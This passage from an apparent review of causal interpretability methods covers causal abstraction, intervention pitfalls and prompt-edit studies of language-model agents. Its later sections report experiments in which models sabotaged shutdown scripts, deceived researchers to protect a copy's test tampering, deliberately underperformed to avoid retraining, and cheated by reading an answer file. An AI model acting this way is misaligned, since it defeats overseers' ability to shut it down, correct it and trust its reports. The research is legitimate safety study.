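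The method also differs from the swaps in the maze because it intervenes on actions after the policy has chosen them. It therefore shows which behaviour makes the agent succeed or fail, but not why the policy chose that behaviour. For example, the first pendulum agent swings better clockwise, but the cause of that asymmetry inside the network remains unknown.

### When any network matches any algorithm

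The most damaging objection to causal abstraction is a proof that, without further restrictions, it is empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the mapping between network and causal model can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm is then a perfect abstraction of any network, for swaps built from real inputs, under five assumptions:

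- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

Roughly, an unrestricted mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Because each input produces distinct activity in a layer, the mapping can recover the whole input from that activity and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. Because some activity produces each output, the mapping can also insert activity that yields the output the algorithm predicts. On the training levels of the platform game, where both hypotheses match the agent's behavior, one unrestricted mapping could give the coin hypothesis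 a score of 100% and another could do the same for the end hypothesis.

The assumptions are fairly mild, and learned mappings came close to the theoretical result even when the network could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues had Pythia language models complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a flexible mapping, the score reached 100% for untrained models with random weights. A random network evidently does not contain an algorithm for working out who receives a gift, so the mapping must have supplied it.

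Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the mapping to linear functions, such as the matrix R above, when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear mappings scored almost perfectly only after the model was trained, and the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a linear mapping may supply some of the answer too. They say they have no formal justification for preferring linear mappings.

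Some evidence supports the restriction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables, and researchers who search with linear tools are unlikely to find non-linear ones. The question is open for game-playing policies.

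A mapping can also be checked on cases its training did not cover, where it should keep working if it has found something real in the network. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its score was low.

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents the months as points on a circle, but it seems to answer "what month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 rather than by moving round the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found linear directions for the answer to month questions and, separately, for the answer to ordinary sums. They then swapped the model's activity along these directions between the two tasks. Activity from "6 + 8" made the model answer a month question with "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Activity from the August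 question made it answer an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from month questions into sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

The model therefore seems to add the numbers and then convert the total to a month. Since neither set of directions was fitted to swaps between tasks, overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Tools that read a network's activity without intervening on it can mislead here, because the circle is present but this step of the calculation does not use it.

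### Swaps that create abnormal states

Copying K alone from level 2 into level 1 gives K its "left" value while W keeps its "right" value, a combination that no training level produced. The rest of the network may therefore respond in ways unrelated to normal play, just as a policy may respond strangely when its input changes in an off-data direction.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose that a layer has two numbers and that its ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from the ordinary state (1, 0) and the second from the ordinary state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the origin and so outside the circle. They prove that the same thing can happen for nearly any shape of data. They also tested three common kinds of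 intervention on real networks and found that, in each, the altered states differed from ordinary ones more than ordinary states differ from each other.

Their small worked example shows how this can mislead. A layer holds four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds three units:

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than 0. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a B into an A, an investigator adds the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

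| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The change flips both decisions, but (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes an A only through unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary input. This unit is the internal counterpart of the bank's unused staff-code field. Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), brings the total back to 0, and the decision no longer flips.

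An altered state can also cause problems that the test doesn't reveal. In a larger version of this network, the altered state produces the intended answer in one context, but in another it produces an unrelated third answer that no ordinary state would produce there. An investigator who tried only the first context would miss this.

Not every abnormal state does harm. If the abnormal part has no effect on the next layer, it doesn't change the output. Whether such a state is acceptable depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final decision may still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

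Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty when they learn where a variable is stored. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped state and the average of ordinary states that have the values the swap was meant to produce. In the platform game, the investigator would compare the swapped state with the state that level 3 produces naturally, because that level has the coin on the left and the end on the right. In a test with ten artificial classes, training on this distance alone cut the gap between swapped and ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Swaps that produced more normal states also tended to work better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues stress that the method reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

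The same concern applies to the maze edit. Mini and colleagues tried a range of values on one maze and chose +5.5 because it had the strongest effect. Their swaps between real mazes are safer evidence, because each channel's activity at least came from an ordinary run.

### Activity that matches but behaviour that doesn't

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that keeping a network's internal state close to a natural one is not enough. They gave language models descriptions of ethical disputes, sometimes adding a suggestion that the narrator was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to edit the activity halfway through a model so that the model would act as if the suggestion had been added or removed.

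They trained one version of the module to reproduce the activity that the other prompt would have caused, and another to reproduce the model's probabilities for each next word. The response text stayed fixed, so that they could compare the probabilities word by word. They measured success as

recovery = 1 − (difference from the target probabilities after the edit) / (difference before it).

For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the module trained on probabilities recovered 47.8%. The module trained on activity recovered 20.4%, even though it matched the activity better. For Gemma-4-E4B-it, the module trained on activity had negative recovery, meaning it left the model's behaviour further from the target than no edit at all. One likely reason is that an average error in activity counts every direction equally, while the output may depend heavily on a few directions.

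Keeping a swap close to ordinary activity helps avoid abnormal states, but it may miss the part that drives the decision. A swap tuned to produce the right decision may do so through an abnormal state, so investigators have to check for both problems. Im and colleagues treat their trained module only as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by copying activity between runs of the original model.

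### Looking for the change on which explanations disagree

Even when swaps work perfectly, researchers still have to choose which ones to try. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a setting much like the one with the coin and the end of the level. Each image contains three handwritten digits. If the first digit is 5 or more, it selects the digit on the right; otherwise, it selects the one on the left. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every answer right from colour alone.

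Ordinary networks learned to rely on colour. After training on up to 60,000 images, they made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed a single digit, the networks were wrong 26% of the time, as often as a rule based only on colour would be. More images of the same kind cannot fix this, because the colour rule and the correct rule both fit all of them. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3%.

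Khanzadeh and colleagues then audited 18 networks built so that a single unit carried the result for each digit. For the networks that had learned from perfectly matched colours, the intended shape-based explanation was off by more than 0.05 in output probability for 32% of the allowed changes. Yet these networks had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, at 100%.

Their remedy is a search with a stopping rule:

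1. Keep every candidate explanation that fits the observations.
2. Find the smallest change on which two remaining candidates disagree.
3. Make that change, observe the network's output, and discard the candidates that predicted it wrongly.
4. Stop when no change within a set size would separate any two that remain.

If the true explanation was among the candidates, all remaining candidates must agree with the network, within the tolerance of 0.05, on every change up to that size. This guarantee held for every permitted change in all 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates. The method resembles the search for the smallest flip, but it looks for the smallest change on which two explanations disagree, whether or not the decision flips. It needed an average of 13.6 changes per image. Trying changes at random until the same stopping rule was met required about eight times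 as much change, counting the size of each one.

The guarantee fails without warning when none of the candidates is correct. In three of the networks, every candidate assumed that a particular unit controlled the choice between left and right, but the choice bypassed that unit. The candidates all predicted the same result from setting the unit, so the search never tested it. With the largest changes allowed, 97% of the runs that could intervene on the unit ended with a false guarantee. Twenty extra changes chosen at random exposed 69% of these. A search that chooses tests on which the candidates disagree therefore also needs some random tests, to catch errors that all the candidates share.

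These networks were unusually easy to audit because the researchers knew which unit represented which digit. In an ordinary network, an investigator would first have to find the variables with a method like distributed alignment search, and would face the objections of Sutter and colleagues and of Grant and colleagues.

### Tracing a flip through the network

Swaps can also show how a known flip works, which the flip alone cannot. Suppose the CoinRun agent runs right in one frame and jumps in a slightly altered one. An investigator can copy the value at one internal location at a time from the network's pass on the altered frame into its pass on the original. If copying the ledge detector's value alone makes the agent jump, the alteration works by changing what the network represents about ledges. If only the coin detector's value has this effect, the alteration works by changing what it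 represents about the coin. If no known location's value does, the flip works in a way that none of the hypotheses covers.

This explains how the flip works, but the agent may normally decide to jump in a different way, since an altered frame can put the ledge detector into a state that no real ledge would. To show that the agent uses the detector during normal play, the investigator has to swap the detector's activity between ordinary levels. That conclusion assumes that the mapping is too simple to compute the answer itself, that the swapped states resemble normal ones, and that at least one of the hypotheses is close to the truth.

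Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a successful intervention supports a claim about what that intervention does under the tested conditions, and that other mechanisms may fit the same results. A high score for the coin hypothesis would be good evidence that the coin's position steers the agent, especially if the end hypothesis failed on the same swaps. It would not establish that the agent aims to collect the coin, because a policy that merely moves towards coins would pass all of these tests.

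## Editing prompts to find out why a language-model agent acted

Swapping activity between runs requires access to a network's internals, which companies often withhold for their largest language models. Anyone who can prompt such a model can still edit the prompt and see whether the model acts differently. Researchers use these prompt edits, which are controlled changes to the model's text or environment, to work out why an agent disobeyed, cheated or lied.

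### What counts as a flip in text

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, so it can act differently on the same prompt. A model that disobeys half of the time will behave differently in half of all pairs of runs, even if nobody edits anything. A flip is therefore a shift in a rate. If p(x) is the probability of the behaviour on prompt x, the effect of an edit is p(x′) − p(x). Researchers estimate it by running each prompt n times, and the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

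√( p(x)(1 − p(x))/n + p(x′)(1 − p(x′))/n ).

With 30 runs of each prompt and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 13 percentage points. A shift of 15 points could easily be chance, but a shift of 50 points almost certainly isn't. The experimenter also has to decide how large a shift counts as a flip.

Distance between texts is harder to define, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Some researchers compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts, but the result then depends on that network too. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that even with an agreed measure, the range of possible texts is unlimited, so it is very hard to confirm that no closer text would have flipped the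 decision.

Most researchers therefore stop looking for the smallest edit that flips the decision, and instead choose an edit for which two explanations of the behaviour predict different results. But an edit to a text rarely changes only one thing. The GPT-4 translation test described earlier may have had this problem, because the added sentence also named the explosive.

### Why models resisted being shut down

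In a dispute over why models resist shutdown, the conclusion can depend heavily on which edit is made to the prompt. Palisade Research designed an experiment in which a model solves a series of maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, it receives a message that the next use of the command will shut it down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

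The wording and position of that instruction mattered. Models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, where a developer sets up the model, than in the user's message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives figures for individual models. Without the instruction, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task brought its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

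Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so accepting the shutdown meant failing the task. The table shows how often each model complied, based on 1,000 runs per version for Gemini and 500 for each of the other two.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
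| No advance warning | 7% | not reported |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% | not reported |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the answers are in | 100% | 100% |

Gemini ran the shutdown command immediately in 7% of runs. The team counted all other runs as non-compliant, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the other 93% were not all sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the scripts. After the advance warning, 16% of runs were still non-compliant, and in some of these Gemini did something more serious, such as renaming the shutdown script or removing its permission to run.

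In those runs, Gemini's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. The team inferred that the model did not know which instruction took priority, and rewrote the message to make this clear. The new message also told Gemini to keep running the command, because the model had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore reflects both changes together, and the published rates don't separate their effects.

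Compliance stayed at 100% even when the model was told that it would be wiped and replaced, which should have strengthened any wish to survive. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could matter for an agent that runs millions of times. The team expects that resistance might reappear in more runs or in a modified environment. Palisade's clarified prompts eliminated less of the resistance in the team's environment than the team's own wording did.

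Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour more simply than a survival drive does. The team treats the results as evidence that models may cause accidents by misunderstanding what users want, and as only weak evidence that models pursue an agenda of their own. It does not rule out a mild preference for staying switched on.

### Whether an instruction can hide a motive

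One critic of these results objected that a motive may still be present when an instruction overrides it. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. A model might recognise this and still give more weight to an explicit order, in which case the clarified message outweighed the motive without removing it. Developers could suppress each unwanted behaviour with its own instruction and leave the reasoning behind all of them intact.

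The delivery robot described earlier supports this objection. Someone who tested it only on routes where its safety rule applied could change the routes' prices without ever changing its choice, and might conclude that it ignored price altogether.

A member of the team replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model protects itself because shutdown would stop it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model protect itself whatever its task. The results fit the narrow kind combined with ordinary obedience, so the experiment gives no extra reason to believe in the general kind, though it doesn't rule that kind out.

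The critic answered that the narrow kind is already the danger, because a model could work out again in every new task that staying on is useful, without any lasting wish to survive. The team member replied that such a model would be much easier to control. If developers can set its goals and limits in plain language each time, they can tell it that accepting shutdown always comes first. This is their real disagreement, and the experiment can't settle it because it tested only a few instructions in one situation.

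Another reader doubted that the original warning was ambiguous, arguing that a student told to hand over their pen if asked during a quiz would not hide it. The team instead compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may suspect another puzzle. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, and 89% of those with one, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, which is some evidence for the team's comparison.

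The version in which shutdown came after the answers is the best evidence about motive because it doesn't rely on an overriding instruction. As in the causal test of intention, the models had already secured the outcome they were supposedly resisting for, and they stopped resisting. This suggests that they resisted for the sake of the task, and that any wish to keep running was too weak to produce resistance by itself. Such a wish could still have added to the resistance while the task was unfinished. An investigator could check this by promising to restart the model unharmed but without its answers. If it resisted just as often, survival was probably not among its reasons.

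Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from Grok 4. He considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The models in this dispute date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

### Changing the suspected motive

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, applied prompt edits to a wider range of suspicious behaviour. They call this work model incrimination, which means building a case for or against a model caught doing something worrying. A model that sabotages its overseers on purpose needs a different response from one that has misunderstood its instructions.

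In one experiment, a model takes a maths test and finds a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself. The note explains that the copy secretly made the test too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in weapons. The researchers then ask the model whether it noticed anything suspicious, and count "no" as deception. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, deceived them 46.9% of the time. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee who gave the same reason, the rate fell to 7.4%, which suggests that R1 wasn't deceiving them only because it objected to the weapons. The rates for other models fell by half at most.

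R1 might have trusted a note from a copy of itself more than one from an employee, so the researchers checked how often its reasoning contained doubts about the note. The rates were similar, at 12.2% for the copy's note and 16.6% for the employee's. R1's reasoning often included the argument that it was the same model as the copy and should therefore act consistently with it. When the researchers repeatedly discarded sentences about the copy's identity and had R1 generate replacements, deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

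Changing the note's author also changes whose misconduct an honest answer would expose, so R1 could have been protecting itself. This is less likely because replacing the note's closing hope that the reader would understand with an invitation to decide for itself greatly reduced the deception, even though an honest answer would still have exposed the same copy. The reason for the tampering also mattered, since R1 rarely concealed tampering that the copy had done for fun. Singh and colleagues conclude that R1's main motive was a wish to be consistent with itself, but admit that they haven't established exactly what this consistency is.

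Their second case looked like self-preservation. A model taking an arithmetic test read a document stating that developers would not deploy models scoring above 50% and would train the ability out of them. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. When the penalty was for a low score instead, it scored below 50% in only about 1% of runs, so it could do the arithmetic.

R1's reasoning showed confusion about whether the user was hinting that it should do badly, so the researchers made two sets of edits to remove the hint while keeping the threat. One removed a phrase about deployment and marked the passage about consequences as a comment for developers. The other moved that passage to a list of past changes and explained that the consequences still applied but the user had not wanted the model to see them. Together, these edits cut underperformance to 4.2% for R1, and from 31.6% to 0%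 for OpenAI's o3.

The objection about overriding instructions is weaker here because these edits contained no instruction for the model to do its best, and the penalty for a high score remained. A model trying to avoid the penalty still had a reason to underperform. However, the edits were long, and using only some of them left part of the behaviour in place, so it is hard to say which words changed the behaviour.

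### When an edit misses its target

In a simpler edit to the arithmetic test, the researchers added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. This would seem to remove any doubt about their wishes, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. R1 often acknowledged the sentence in its reasoning, then gave more weight to the document and deliberately got half of the answers wrong. Someone who tried only this edit and did not read the reasoning might have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour and self-preservation explained the rest.

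Another edit introduced a new motive. The reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. It could also cheat by opening the file that held the answer, and did so in 76.8% of runs. To see whether it was cheating because it wanted to pass a test, the researchers presented the task as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell to 56.5%, which suggests that the test mattered somewhat. But in the casual version, Kimi more often treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a fresh reason to look through the files. The true effect of removing the test may therefore have been larger than 20 points. (In a third case, about a funding email, one edit had little effect until the researchers removed other motives.)

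From these cases, Singh and colleagues draw six rules for a good edit:

- Rule out dull explanations first, such as the model simply following an instruction.
- Choose an edit for which the competing explanations clearly predict different behaviour.
- Decide which underlying factor the edit should change, such as whether the model believes it is under threat.
- Check that the edit changed how the model understood the situation, usually by reading its reasoning.
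- If no edit can reach the factor directly, try several unrelated edits that should each affect it, and see whether the results agree.
- Look for anything else that the edit changed.

The fourth rule relies on written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced the model. A model's account can also depend on how someone asks. After cheating, Kimi called opening the file legitimate about 80% of the time when asked about its own action, but never when the question described the same act in the third person. The researchers therefore recommend combining prompt edits with other methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

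### Thousands of edits at once

Investigations like these take a lot of human effort. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated them with a system called CHIVE, at a cost of about one or two dollars per investigation. It works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
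3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new responses to each version, and measure how often the behaviour occurs. The same yes-or-no question defines the behaviour throughout.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b", which does not change what the function does, reduced that to 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did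 not.

This small edit is good evidence that Gemma was relying on the names rather than working through the arithmetic. The names occur in ordinary code, the edit left the correct answer unchanged, and further edits confirmed the explanation.

Many small edits reveal much less about why the model acted. A slight change in a prompt's wording might lead the model to name a story's main character Anna instead of Sarah, for no reason anyone can identify. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases before using their results to test other methods. They removed explanations too vague to name a concrete cause, and edits that had changed several things at once. They also described each edit by its purpose, had an agent write it again in its own words, and kept only the effects that reappeared.

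For Gemma, the filter for concrete causes, which also balanced the numbers of true and false claims, cut 4,433 claims about the effects of edits to 1,637. The filter for reproducibility left 1,433, and the filter for single changes left 1,294. A search for the smallest text edit that flips a decision has no such safeguards, so it could well stop at an edit that flips the decision by chance, such as changing Sarah to Anna.

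They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as leaving it alone if the rate moved by at most 15. They then asked whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to predict which edits work. The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit. In some trials, it could also consult one of three tools:

- **Activation oracle:** a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.
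- **Natural-language autoencoder:** a model that describes the activity in words.
- **Sparse autoencoder:** the kind of network described earlier, here with a description in words for each feature.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers scored predictions by the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one. For Gemma, the tools changed this chance by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings tried, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result was similar for a second target model and for predictors from two other companies.

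The tools usually detected both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but seldom any link between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the causal relationship in only 0.6% of cases. This fits the earlier finding that a network can represent something without using it for a decision. In this test, the predictor could only read the network's activity, so the results aren't evidence against interchange interventions, which change that activity.

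Karvonen and colleagues caution in a summary of their work that most of their cases were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. The same kinds of tool have helped to find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Companies also use them to judge what a model believed, for example that bypassing a permission was legitimate. But that finding is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it believed otherwise, which is again a claim about what would flip the decision. The researchers regard such causal claims as only suggestive until someone tests them with an edit.

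### One sentence in an agent's reasoning

Researchers can also edit the text that an agent writes to itself before acting. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid drawn in text, moving left, right, up or down to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They stopped its reasoning at various points, inserted a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose a move immediately.

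The effect depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it made in the unedited run. The table covers the 201 cases in which the inserted sentence recommended a different move.

| Probability of the original move | Switched to the recommended move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Two controls show that the content of the sentence mattered. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so extra text alone can't explain most of the switches. A sentence supporting the model's current choice raised the average probability of that choice from 0.757 to 0.989. Editing the model's internal activity had far less effect. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with another move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push of equal size. Replacing the activity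 for the last 12 pieces of reasoning text with activity from another decision worked in only 20.8% of cases.

This is strong evidence that the model's reasoning text influences its moves, at least in this one small world. It reveals little about why the model preferred its original move, because the inserted sentence supplied an answer that two agents with different goals could both follow. The forced choice also prevented further reasoning, in which the model might have corrected the error.

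### Asking models for their own flips

The quickest way to find a change that flips a model's decision might be to ask the model. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on questions with only two to four inputs, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They ran each model on every possible combination of inputs, 1,600 to 1,936 per topic, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary lay. They then asked the model how a given case would have to change for the model to give the other answer.

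If d is the distance measure, x′ is the model's suggestion and x* is the true smallest flip, then the suggestion overshoots by

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*).

The measure divides each feature's change by that feature's full range and averages the results, so 1 is the distance between inputs at opposite extremes of every feature.

When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the answer, o3's suggestions always worked but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. For example, when asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 often proposed the largest house allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models usually changed the input too little. On income, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest change that worked 14.9% of the time on average, and no model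 exceeded 32% on any topic.

Three other distance measures gave the same pattern for one of the models, so the choice of measure did not cause it. The models' decision boundaries were also stable enough to find. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, the answers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B changed only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly.

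The models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a version of DeepSeek R1 treated the task as a question about some other system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved a lot, including on kinds of prompt that were not in their training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. When two small models were trained on each other's results, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The models had apparently learnt from the data how such systems behave, without any special access to their own workings. Investigators should therefore still run the edit when they can.

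Models also give reasons without anyone asking for a flip, and an edit can test those. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four models the choice of checking for safety problems before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one scored nothing. If p is the probability of a problem, c is the cost of checking and any problem would ruin the launch, checking gains

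150p − c

points on average. At a cost of 30, it loses 15 points when p is 10% and gains 75 when p is 70%. This overstates the case for checking, since some of the possible problems were trivial, but a model that weighed up expected gains should still respond strongly to p.

The models' explanations nearly always described this kind of weighing-up. But raising p from 10% to 70% increased the rate of checking by at most 21 percentage points for any model. Tafveez then changed one factor at a time in cases where a model had skipped the check. Removing the cost reversed the decision in 91% to 100% of cases, and the models nearly always mentioned it. Replacing scattered background records with a named report that the model could search for reversed 48% to 80% of decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change.

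These figures come from selected cases, with only 25 per model for the named report. Across the full set of scenarios, changes in how the evidence was presented left 74% to 97% of decisions unchanged. Adding the report also required rewording the statements about probability and severity, and a changed number is easier to mention than a changed description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed the opposite mismatch. It mentioned the higher probability of a problem in more than 90% of its explanations, but changed its decision in only 30% of those cases. Someone who relied on its explanations would think probability was one of its main reasons, and could easily miss the report, which had changed more of its decisions.

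## Backup and joint reasons: what one flip leaves out

Changing one factor at a time, as Tafveez did, can miss a reason. If a policy has two reasons for an action and each is enough on its own, removing either one does not change the action. An investigator who tests each reason separately would conclude that neither matters.

### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

Suppose a second bank lends to anyone who has both a high income and a steady job, and also to anyone who has a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the applicant doesn't. Call these features A, B and C. The rule is then

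lend if (A and B) or C.

One applicant has a high income, a steady job and a guarantor. The guarantor alone is enough to secure the loan, and so are the income and job together. No single change flips the decision, so the bank refuses only if the applicant loses the guarantor and at least one of the other two.

Let π(x) be the policy's action on input x. A sufficient set is a set of features whose values in x guarantee the action π(x), whatever values the other features take. A flipping set is a set of features in x such that changing only those features can produce a different action.

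- S is sufficient if π(x′) = π(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on the features in S.
- F is a flipping set if π(x′) ≠ π(x) for some input x′ that agrees with x on every feature outside F.

A sufficient set or a flipping set is minimal if it no longer works when any member is left out. For this applicant, the minimal sufficient sets are {income, steady job} and {guarantor}, and the minimal flipping sets are {income, guarantor} and {steady job, guarantor}. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. All three features are relevant here, but each smallest flip omits one of them. If income is easier to change than the job, the smallest flip changes income and the guarantor and omits the steady job.

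### How each kind of set determines the other

A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The minimal sets that hit both {A, C} and {B, C} are {C} and {A, B}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. A set that hits both {A, B} and {C} must contain C and either A or B, so the minimal ones are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are the minimal flipping sets.

Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every flipping set. Otherwise, someone could flip the decision without changing anything in the sufficient set, which is impossible by definition. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flipping set is sufficient, because the features outside it contain no flipping set and so changing them cannot flip the decision.

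*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a duality of this kind for explanations that hold over all possible inputs, building on 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved the version for a single input, which applies to the loan applicant's case.

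The 2019 paper illustrates the duality with a program that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table. It predicts "yes" if the restaurant has some customers and the expected wait is no more than an hour. It also predicts "yes" if it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band and the expected wait is no more than an hour. When all these conditions hold, raising the expected wait above an hour flips the prediction by itself. This flip changes the fewest features, but it leaves out the number of customers, the day and the price. Those features appear only in two larger minimal flipping sets, one containing the number of customers and the day, the other the number of customers and the price.

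When features have a limited set of possible values, the duality implies that every feature in a minimal flipping set is relevant, but one such set need not contain every relevant feature. To find them all, an investigator needs all the minimal flipping sets or all the minimal sufficient sets. A feature that can flip the decision on its own belongs to every sufficient set. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls this property necessity and distinguishes it from relevance. An auditor who wants to know whether a refusal could rest on race has to check whether race is relevant.

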